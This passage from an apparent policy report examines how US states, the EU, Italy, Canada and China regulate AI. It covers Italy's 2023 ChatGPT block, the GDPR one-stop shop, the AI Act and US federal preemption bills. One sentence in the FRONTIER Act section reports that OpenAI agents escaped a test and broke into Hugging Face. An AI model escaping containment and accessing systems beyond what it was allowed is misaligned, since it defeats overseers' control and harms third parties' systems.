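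Defenders of the state laws reply that influence on a national market is ordinary. As Gorsuch wrote in the pork case, companies that sell in several states "must normally comply with the laws of those various States". Illinois and New York filed briefs supporting California in that case, years before passing their own frontier AI laws. Twenty-six states and the federal government supported the farmers.

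Frazier's distinction between pigs and models is sound, but it matters less for the farmers' first argument than for their second. The Court rejected the first, a general ban on state laws with effects elsewhere, because it found no such rule in its precedents, and that remains true whether or not a product can be split by state. The distinction matters more for the second, where a court weighs burdens, because a company that cannot make a separate version for one state must bear the cost of that state's rule across its whole business. Frazier acknowledges that scholars disagree about where the limit on extraterritorial laws comes from and that the Supreme Court has given little clear guidance.

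A related test would be whether a service can tell where its users are. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh proposed it for internet laws and argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that the pork ruling supports it. Under this test, New York's rules on chatbots for children would be easier to defend than a rule on training, because a company can give New York users a different chatbot but not a separately trained model.

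SB 53 and the RAISE Act should be fairly safe from this kind of challenge. They treat local and outside developers alike, and publishing a framework costs little compared with training a model. OpenAI has proposed writing the requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That suggests the company is more worried about further state rules than about the existing ones.

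A mandatory safety standard or kill switch would be easier to challenge in court, because the burden would be larger and would fall on users everywhere. The state could argue that preventing mass deaths matters far more than giving pigs larger pens, but it would have trouble proving how likely those deaths were. The court has not ruled on xAI's similar claim against Colorado's 2024 act.

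## Italy's block on ChatGPT, Europe's common rules and Canada's provinces

American courts have not settled how far one state may regulate a product that companies sell nationwide. The European Union settled much of that question in advance by writing a single AI law for its 27 members and limiting what each can add. That law did not yet exist in the spring of 2023, when Italy acted alone against ChatGPT.

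### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some subscribers' payment details and let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and lacked an adequate legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it on April 28.

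The Garante was enforcing the GDPR, which applies in every member state. Italy's rules were therefore the same as its neighbours', but Italy enforced them sooner.

Programmers are easy to follow through such a block because the code-sharing website GitHub records when they make each change. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), written within three weeks of the block, compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. On a typical day, about 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release. The block lowered that share in Italy by 1.2 percentage points, or about 50%, on the first two working days, after which it recovered. The block had no measurable effect on users' total activity or on releases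 by users who listed no organisation.

The 50% figure still circulates, but the two economists replaced that paper a year later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain from Monday to Thursday in the weeks before and after the block, again using difference-in-differences. The share of Italians who produced any code on a given day, about 23%, hardly changed, but Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or request).

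Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's code was often wrong in ways beginners could not spot, though they acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

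Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using data from a longer period. They compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal during the eight weeks before the block, its four weeks, and the four weeks after. Losing ChatGPT cut Italian developers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When the service returned, the Italians reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more. Beginners gained the most output from having ChatGPT.

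The longer study is probably the better guide to the harm from the block, because programmers take weeks to write, test and fix software. However, both studies cover many users but only one blocked country. Anything else that set Italy apart that month, such as its public holidays, would look like an effect of the block.

### Ways around the block

Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured demand for tools that hide a user's location, comparing Italy with a weighted blend of other EU countries. On April 3, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs were 52.2 points higher in Italy than in the blend, and they averaged 20.6 points higher over the week. These are points on Google's 100-point scale, not percentages of Italian searches.

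Not everyone who searches for a VPN goes on to use one, so they also looked at Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of Italians using its "bridges" rose by about 9% over the week. Bridges are unlisted entry points that are harder for websites to detect. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could also have turned to rival chatbots such as Google's Bard. But in April 2023 Bard was officially open only in the United States and the United Kingdom, so most Italians would have needed a VPN to use Bard too.

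As with the age-check laws, evasion by residents doesn't count towards the leakage rate, but it made the block less effective. An Italian who reached ChatGPT through a VPN gave OpenAI the same personal data as before, but appeared to be in another country, where the Garante's order did not apply.

### What OpenAI changed, and for whom

On April 11 the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet its conditions for returning to Italy. Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the conditions, some of which covered only users in Italy. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about its use of data, and let people object to training on their data and correct or delete false statements about themselves. It also had to stop claiming that its contract with users justified training on their data.

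Together, Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023), the law firm Lewis Silkin's note *At the speed of AI* (2023) and the account in Privacy Laws & Business show that OpenAI gave different people different protections.

| Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Public notice about the data used for training | Everywhere |
| Form for objecting to the use of one's data in training | Europe |
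| Way to have false personal information deleted | Europe |
| Welcome-back page with links to the new policy | Italy |

Three days before the service returned to Italy, OpenAI also gave users everywhere a setting that kept their chats out of training. The company may have been planning this already, so it is unclear how much the Garante influenced the change.

People elsewhere in Europe therefore gained rights from the block and kept their access to ChatGPT, while Italians lost theirs for four weeks. About 6.6 EU residents live outside Italy for each one inside. If all EU residents benefited equally from the new form, the leakage rate would be about −6.6. But nobody seems to have measured how many people used the form, and an objection does not remove someone's data from a model that OpenAI has already trained.

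The form for Europeans also fits what American websites did after the GDPR took effect. OpenAI restricted the form to one continent because it could do so easily. It did not offer the right to object to Americans, who had no GDPR.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states followed Italy by opening investigations in 2023. It argues that this pressure also pushed OpenAI and other AI companies to set up European offices, which they would not have done voluntarily. Such pressure works only on a company that wants to stay in the market. Italy has also banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for failing to engage with the GDPR's requirements, and the ban was still in force in March 2026.

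### The fine and the Irish office

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over how it launched ChatGPT and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI appealed, and on March 18, 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the decision without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The court relied on the GDPR's "one-stop shop". When a company handles personal data in several member states, the authority in the country of its main EU office takes the lead, and the others cooperate with it. The Garante opened its case against OpenAI on January 26, 2024. Twenty days later, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU base. The court held that the Garante had opened the case lawfully but should have handed it to Ireland as soon as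 the Commission recognised the subsidiary.

The Garante had argued that Ireland's role began only on February 15, 2024, so Italy kept jurisdiction over offences that OpenAI had completed before then. It had already sent Ireland its file on conduct that was still continuing. The judge found no legal basis for treating completed and continuing offences differently. She relied on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that pending cases move to the new lead authority.

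*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article summarised in *Establish, Then Escape* for a French research group on AI regulation, criticises this reasoning. Ireland becomes the lead authority because OpenAI has an office there, so it may have no power over conduct that ended before the office existed. In that case no authority can punish ChatGPT's launch, even though it affected people in every member state. DeepSeek could test the ruling. It has no EU office, so about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel, and on the court's reasoning it could defeat every pending fine by opening an office.

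This objection is persuasive, though a single national court decided the case and the EU's Court of Justice may still disagree. The Garante has taken its decision off its website, but its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes the removal as temporary. No other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

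### Complaints about Ireland

Google, Meta, TikTok and many other technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a regulator in a country of about 5 million people leads most of the important cases. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* notes that regulators in Germany and France, legal scholars and privacy advocates have criticised this system for years, mainly because they consider Ireland slow and lenient. In December 2020, for example, Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp €30–50 million. The other authorities used the Board to make it reconsider, and in 2021 it fined WhatsApp €225 million.

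If the critics are right, weak enforcement in Dublin affects all the other members, because they can usually act on their own only through urgent measures lasting up to three months. A company can benefit just by choosing where to put its European office, without moving its product or its customers. But firms also have other reasons to choose Ireland, such as low taxes and an English-speaking workforce, so the number of offices there does not show that lenient privacy enforcement attracted them.

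Ireland's recent record on AI is better than its reputation. In June 2024 its regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the regulator went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. In both cases one authority obtained a result for the whole EU, which Italy had only partly achieved by blocking ChatGPT. A 2025 EU regulation will set deadlines for cross-border cases, but only from 2027.

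### One AI law for 27 countries

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. Its first recital, as reproduced on the unofficial guide artificialintelligenceact.eu, bars member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. The European Commission's *Recital 8* says that systems covered by the common rules benefit from the free movement of goods and services. A company whose hiring software meets the Act's requirements in Portugal can therefore sell it in Finland without meeting extra Finnish requirements.

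EU members keep a few powers. They can give workers more protection from employers' use of AI and limit face recognition in public places more strictly than the Act does. They also control most criminal law. In 2025 Italy made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes, punishable by up to five years in prison. These exceptions mostly concern how people in a country use AI, which a government can regulate without changing the product sold elsewhere.

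The Act also has a way to stop a dangerous product from moving to the next country, for example if Dutch officials conclude that a talking toy is unsafe for children.

1. They examine the toy and order its maker to correct the fault, usually within 15 working days at most. The maker has to correct it in every member state where it sells the toy.
2. If the maker doesn't comply, the Dutch can restrict or ban the toy at home. The European Commission's *Article 79* explains that they must also notify the Commission and the other members.
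3. The other members then have three months to object, or 30 days if the toy breaks one of the Act's outright bans. These periods appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 81*.
4. If nobody objects, all members have to act against the toy. If someone does, the Commission decides for everyone.

Arizona had no such duty when California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in 2016, and it welcomed the cars within days. Under the European procedure, a company could sell the toy in other countries for a few more months, but it could not permanently move its sales to a more lenient country.

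The procedure also avoids the problem with Ireland, because any member can act against a risky system on its market, wherever the maker has its office. But it works only if a member acts, and many missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their enforcement authorities. If only careless authorities have seen a product, it could stay on sale across the EU.

### Shopping for a test scheme

The Act also requires member states to set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. Ahern (2025) warns in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that national schemes are taking different approaches and may interpret the Act differently. Companies might then practise "sandbox arbitrage" by applying to the country with the easiest scheme. Member states have a reason to compete, since an early sandbox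 may attract AI businesses.

The harm would spread when the product was sold in other countries. If one country's officials wrongly advised a company that its credit-scoring tool met the Act's standard on bias, the company could sell the tool in the other 26 countries. Officials there would have to take the first country's report on the tests into account, though they could still act against the tool.

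Ahern also gives reasons to expect little shopping around. Sandboxes are voluntary, they cannot relax the law, and a company that completes one gets no presumption that its system complies. Companies may also worry about revealing secrets to a regulator. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith escapes fines while in the sandbox, but it can choose the ordinary route of technical standards and formal checks instead. The danger is therefore mostly theoretical so far. Ahern studied the member states' preparations in June 2025, when most had yet to open a sandbox, and wants the Commission to issue common rules before countries settle into different practices.

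### Enforcement after the delays

The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and lending, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* presents the amendment as a simplification. Colorado applicants rejected by software will therefore have rights under the state's new AI law almost a year before Europeans have them under the AI Act. Europeans already have some rights over automated decisions under the GDPR.

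In December 2026, national authorities can enforce the Act's bans and some transparency duties, but not the rules on hiring or lending tools. The procedure by which one country can bind the others has applied since August, but no requirements yet apply to the systems it was mainly designed for. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) notes that the amendment kept the duty to register high-risk systems in an EU database. Registration may eventually help authorities in one country see what companies are selling in another.

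The Commission supervises the developers of general models such as those behind ChatGPT. Its Omnibus proposal also sought to have its AI Office supervise products that those developers build on their own models. Moving that work to Brussels would reduce the effect of uneven national enforcement, but fewer authorities could then act if the Commission did not.

### The European ban on undressing apps

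The Omnibus also added a ban that applies much sooner. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI "nudification" apps and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

Until then, members had to rely on other laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority provisionally ordered the company behind Clothoff, an undressing app, to stop processing personal data (Garante, 2026). The company is based in the British Virgin Islands. If the app responded to such an order only by blocking users in Italy, a man in Austria could still use it to make a fake nude image of a woman in Milan.

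A ban across the EU also covers him. In the earlier example, 70 of every 100 such images came from people in the victim's own state. If another 15 came from elsewhere in the EU, a ban in one country would prevent at most 70, and a ban in all 27 member states would prevent up to 85. The remaining 15 would come from outside the EU, where the ban would help only if the developer changed the tool for everyone.

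The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue for banned practices, but authorities can't easily collect from offshore companies with no assets in Europe. Large companies such as xAI have more to lose. In January 2026, X promised to block some images wherever they were illegal, and that promise now has to cover the whole EU.

### Quebec's rule on automated decisions

Canada has no federal AI law. Its government proposed one in Bill C-27, but the bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Provinces could control who entered during the pandemic, most successfully through the Atlantic bubble, but they have no similar barrier against software. Two provinces have adopted rules that national companies must follow.

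Quebec's Law 25 reformed the province's privacy rules in stages. Since September 2023, a business that uses personal information to make a decision entirely by automation has had to tell the person. If the person asks, it must also explain which information it used and the main factors behind the decision, let them correct errors, and let them put their case to an employee who can review the decision. The maximum penalty is C$25 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

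The law covers only decisions made "exclusively" by machine. If a bank's software rejects a credit card application by itself, the applicant has these rights. If an employee approves each rejection, the applicant may not have them, even if the employee always agrees with the software. Colorado's new act also covers software that plays more than a trivial role in a decision.

Quebec has about 22% of Canada's population but only about 2.4% of the combined population of Canada and the United States. In the earlier example with a fixed cost of $8 million, a company applied a state's rule to everyone if the state had more than 20% of its users, and built a separate version if it had between 1.6% and 20%. By those thresholds, a Canadian bank would extend Quebec's rule to the whole country, while an American company would confine it to Quebec. But the bank might also build a separate version, because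 many companies already run a French-language service for Quebec, which makes doing so cheaper.

Nobody seems to have tested what companies do in the way Tran and colleagues tested websites for California's opt-out links. Older rules provide some evidence that companies avoid Quebec when a separate version isn't worth the trouble. For years, companies running prize contests across North America excluded Quebec residents because of the province's special paperwork and fees. Quebec abolished most of those requirements in 2023.

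Clearview AI left all of Canada in 2020, not only the provinces with their own privacy laws, while privacy commissioners were investigating it. In 2021 Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta ordered it to stop collecting photographs of their residents without consent and to delete those it had. Clearview argued that it couldn't tell which photographs showed residents of a particular province. A company that can't separate people by province must either apply such an order to everyone or resist it, and Clearview went to court.

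### Ontario's rule on job advertisements

Since January 1, 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. They do not have to explain how the software works or offer a human review. The rule does not apply to jobs performed entirely outside the province.

Adding the statement costs an employer almost nothing, and Ontario has almost two-fifths of Canada's population. A company that uses the same software to hire in Toronto and Winnipeg may find it easiest to put the same sentence in every advertisement. When a remote job is open to people across Canada, they all read the same advertisement.

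A researcher could compare each company's advertisements in Ontario and Manitoba before and after the rule began, but no such study seems to exist. Even if the sentence has spread, it may not help applicants decide where to apply, because an employer that is unsure whether its software counts as AI can protect itself by writing in every advertisement that it "may use AI".

### Local experiments in China

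Chinese cities and provinces also write their own AI rules. In 2022, Shenzhen and Shanghai each passed regulations to promote the industry. Wu, in *Techno-Federalism*, contrasts Brandeis's laboratories with a Chinese method that the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls "point-to-surface". Local officials try out a policy, and national leaders decide whether to spread it. National leaders can also end an experiment that harms other regions, which no American state can do to its neighbour. Companies still have an incentive to shop for lenient rules. Wu argues that technology companies in both countries exploit differences between local governments, and that local officials in both sometimes protect local firms.

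## The fight over federal preemption

China's national leaders can end a local experiment that harms other regions. The US Congress has a similar power, because valid federal laws override conflicting state laws. Since 2025, Republican leaders, the White House and some members of both parties have proposed using that power against state AI laws. Congress had passed none of their proposals by early December 2026.

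### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. Senators rewrote the clause as a condition on broadband money, because Senate rules restrict budget bills to taxing and spending. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports.

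That November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating similar language. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but left it out in December. Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had opposed the attempt. According to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, they stressed the states' role in protecting consumers while there were no federal rules.

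On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose the federal broadband money left over after they had paid for building networks.

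On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about state AI laws. Under the statement, federal law would override any conflicting parts of a law like Colorado's 2024 act, which the state had replaced seven weeks before the vote.

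### What a president or an agency can do alone

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can displace a state law by saying so in a statute. A court can also find that Congress displaced it by implication, because nobody could obey both laws, the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or Congress left no room for state rules on the subject. Either way, there must be a federal statute or a binding regulation that a statute authorizes.

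An executive order is an instruction to federal officials and cannot cancel a state law. The task force can sue, but it has to persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law, just as a private company would have to. The Justice Department made that kind of argument when it joined xAI's suit against Colorado. A suit can still influence legislators before any ruling, because defending a law costs money and the state might lose.

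The threat to withhold broadband money is also legally doubtful. The Supreme Court held in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that Congress may attach conditions to grants if they are clear and related to the program's purpose. The president can add only conditions that a statute allows, and the link between a state's chatbot law and rural broadband is weak. But a state may not want to risk the money for a disclosure law. If it could lose $200 million and thinks the administration has a one-in-four chance of winning in court, its expected loss is $50 million.

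There is little sign that the threat stopped many states. Six months after the order, Levy found that states were increasingly regulating AI, though with narrower bills than before. He attributed the narrower scope to governors who had vetoed or otherwise blocked broader bills as too burdensome for the industry. States passed slightly fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but the order is only one possible reason.

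The FTC's statement, if the agency adopts it, will have even less legal force. A policy statement announces how an agency intends to read the law, and courts do not have to agree. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration that its labeling rules displaced state lawsuits over drugs. EPIC, the privacy group, told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. That is slightly too broad, because a binding FTC regulation can override a conflicting state law if it stays within the powers Congress gave the agency. But the FTC has not proposed one here.

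Trump's order had suggested a theory for the statement. Under this theory, a state law that makes an AI system alter truthful answers would force its developer to break the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The theory might apply to a rule that pushed a lender to adjust its results by race, but it does not fit a rule that makes the lender explain a refusal, because explaining the refusal doesn't change the system's answer. Most state AI laws that bind companies require some kind of disclosure, so the theory would reach few of them even if a court accepted it.

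### The bills of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it combined preemption with federal rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the rules covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification for frontier models. The draft would also raise the yearly budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation from $15 million to $100 million, according to the sponsors' questions and answers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

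In return, states would have lost the power to regulate model development for three years. They could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The freeze would have covered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the Illinois law on frontier models, and California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data.

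The draft satisfied neither side. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* includes a critic's complaint that it would replace a state floor with a federal ceiling. The same week, a leading House Democrat undercut the draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a party split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

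Obernolte and Trahan then moved the rules on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on July 23 in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In the Senate, one draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. An outline from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office would also preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had led the effort to strike the ten-year moratorium, so she had apparently objected to preemption without a federal substitute.

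By mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress, and Trump still opposed regulation. The November midterms then changed who would write the next version, since Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

On November 19, Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stand, and federal rules would apply wherever state law is weaker or missing. On the same day, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced a rival plan, the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors have not yet turned the outline into a bill, and how it would treat state laws will depend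 on the wording.

Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 expire with the old Congress, and sponsors must reintroduce them. Trump can veto anything the new Congress passes, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A federal floor that Democrats like will therefore need many Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature.

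### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, is the most detailed preemption proposal so far. It uses the same computing threshold as the state laws and is stricter in several ways.

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers count as "large" | Those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
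| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Must developers report losing control of a model? | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes |
| Power to suspend a model | No | Yes, for the US Secretary of Commerce |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying a suspension |
| Who can sue for fines | California's attorney general | The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |

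When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, California officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report. The federal bill's wider definition of an incident would probably have required one, because it includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is injured. State attorneys general who opted in would also receive incident reports, whereas California does not have to share its reports with other states.

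In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the targets. The word "new" is a drafting weakness because California could argue that duties already in force are not new.

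States would keep laws that apply to all businesses, rules for people and companies that use AI, laws protecting minors, and control over their own governments' AI. New York's ban on unsafe chatbot features for children would therefore survive. Colorado's new act probably would too, because its duties concern jobs and loans rather than catastrophic risk. AB 2013, which the June draft would have displaced, would also probably survive, unless a court decided that a summary of training data relates to catastrophic risk.

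The bill covers only disclosures, audits and reports, which leaves out the state rules that would cost outsiders most. California's governor has ordered agencies to draft rules on subjects including independent checks and kill switches. The bill would block the independent checks but does not expressly cover kill switches. A developer could still argue that a state shutdown order obstructs the federal system for suspending models, and a court would have to decide. If the bill's main aim were to stop one state from governing the rest, it would have covered shutdown orders first.

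The bill could also leave some dangerous models unregulated. The federal official in charge could raise the computing and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If a model below the thresholds turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to amend the act to cover it. It is unclear whether a state could regulate it in the meantime, because the preemption clause refers to "an AI model" of any size, but the bill defines catastrophic risk as something only frontier models cause.

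Floor preemption would remove this problem, since a state could always cover more models. But Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective." Some comparisons are easy. A state law that requires reports within 24 hours is at least as protective as a federal rule that allows 72. A state audit required on top of the federal one is harder to judge, because the state would see it as an independent check and a developer would see it as duplication. Federal health privacy law already works as a floor, and its regulations require comparing state and federal rules provision by provision. That approach would suit the FRONTIER Act better than judging which law is stricter overall.

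### Four designs compared

Congress can ban state rules without writing its own (a moratorium), set a national rule that states may not exceed (a ceiling), set a minimum that they may exceed (a floor), or leave state law alone. The earlier example for Oates's theorem shows how much the effects of these options depend on the product. Suppose three states of equal size want a rule's strictness to be 8, 5 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their residents' dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the strictness they get and the strictness they want. The table gives the total dissatisfaction for all three states. If companies can offer only one version of a product, they follow the strictest state's rule.

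| Design | Separate version for each state | One version for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No preemption | 0 | 45 |
| Floor at 4 | 4 | 45 |
| Ceiling at 5, which all must follow | 18 | 18 |
| Moratorium, no federal rule | 93 | 93 |

In this example, a floor does almost no harm where separate versions are possible, as with a chatbot's behavior or a bank's loan decisions. For the training of a frontier model, a floor is no better than having no federal law, because the state that wants 8 still sets the rule for everyone. A ceiling at 5 is better, but only because 5 is a good compromise. A ceiling at 2 would again produce a total of 45, and the strictest state would now be the worst off.

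These totals leave out harm that crosses borders. In the first example of leakage, a rule prevented 100 cases at home but 30 reappeared next door, so it prevented only 70 overall.

A moratorium would give up all 70. Nothing would leak between states, because no state would have a rule to escape, and strict states could not impose costs on others. States would stop experimenting for ten years, except under general laws on fraud or discrimination, which the 2025 clause would have left in force.

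A federal floor as strict as the first state's rule would stop the 30 cases from moving and keep the whole gain. With a lower floor, some would still move. Strict states could still impose costs on other states, so a floor does the least for companies that complain about the patchwork of state laws. States could try stricter rules but not looser ones, and those that stayed at the minimum would give researchers a comparison group.

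A ceiling also puts a rule in every state, so it can stop leakage between states. Of the designs that include rules, it is the only one that reliably ends exported costs. But its protection depends on the federal rule and the officials who enforce it. If the federal government stops enforcing the rule, no state can replace it with its own. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, although a federal suit over the same violation would put their suits on hold. A ceiling also ends state experiments in the areas it covers, and with one rule everywhere, it is hard to tell whether the rule works.

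Without preemption, the 30 cases move, strict states impose costs on other states, and states can try any policy the courts allow. States can also protect outsiders unintentionally, as some did with opt-out links. L is then negative, and a federal ceiling could leave outsiders worse off.

None of the four designs affects harm from abroad. A federal rule would apply to foreign developers of open-weight models, and the federal government has more ways than California to pressure them, but anyone could still download a model that is already public.

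### What a patchwork costs

The most widely circulated figures come from privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, estimated that if all 50 states passed privacy laws, companies would together pay between $98 billion and $112 billion a year because of laws passed by states other than their own. Over ten years, that would exceed $1 trillion. The foundation estimated that California's law alone would cost $78 billion a year, of which $32 billion, or 41%, would fall outside California.

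Another estimate for the same law is hard to reconcile with that one. In 2019, consultants working for California's attorney general put the initial cost of compliance at up to $55 billion, assuming about $50,000 for a company with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. This was mostly a one-time cost, whereas the foundation expected a larger cost every year.

Both are forecasts, not records of what companies spent. The foundation's figure also includes income lost because advertising becomes less effective, which is a cost to advertisers but a result that people who opted out of tracking wanted. It leaves out any benefit to people in other states, which could be large if companies extend the law's protections nationwide.

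The total also depends on how much work a company can reuse. Suppose complying with one state's AI law costs a company $100,000, and 80% of that work can be reused in each additional state. Complying in 12 states would cost $320,000 ($100,000 + 11 × $20,000), compared with $1.2 million if nothing could be reused. Replacing the state laws with one equally strict federal rule would save $220,000 in the first case and $1.1 million in the second. An estimate that multiplies the cost of one law by the number of states assumes that no work can be reused.

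For AI laws, the first case seems closer to the truth, because most of them impose no requirements on private companies and the three frontier laws share most of their definitions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Small companies have a better complaint, because a startup may spend more on finding out which laws apply than on obeying them, and it has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost. But the preemption in the FRONTIER Act would save most startups nothing, since the state laws it displaces apply only to companies that train frontier models. Engine's startups worry mostly about rules on the use of AI, which the bill leaves to the states.

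### Conflicting laws and competition with China

State laws conflict only when obeying one means disobeying another. A company can deal with most of the differences between them by following the strictest version, though supporters of preemption often describe the laws as contradictory.

The closest example is in employment, where Illinois's AI rule prohibits discriminatory effects, while Texas's prohibits only intentional discrimination. An employer that raised one racial group's scores to comply in Illinois could be discriminating intentionally under Texas's rule. It could avoid this by dropping the question that causes the gap in scores, or by scoring applicants in the two states separately. Federal civil rights law has contained the same tension for decades.

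Deeper conflicts could still appear. One state might require a chatbot to tell parents about a child's suicidal thoughts while another forbids it to reveal a conversation without consent. A company could apply each rule by location, though not always reliably. That would not work for conflicting rules about training. If one state required developers to filter a kind of material out of their training data and another forbade such filtering as censorship, no single model could comply with both. No two states have passed such a pair of laws, but the possibility is a better argument for a federal rule on training than the current differences between reporting deadlines.

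President Trump and other supporters of preemption also argue that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. The argument has some force where states cannot enforce their laws against Chinese developers, because the laws then burden only domestic companies. Frameworks and reports cost a developer little compared with training a model, but a mandatory test that delayed each model by two months would matter much more, whether a state or Congress required it.

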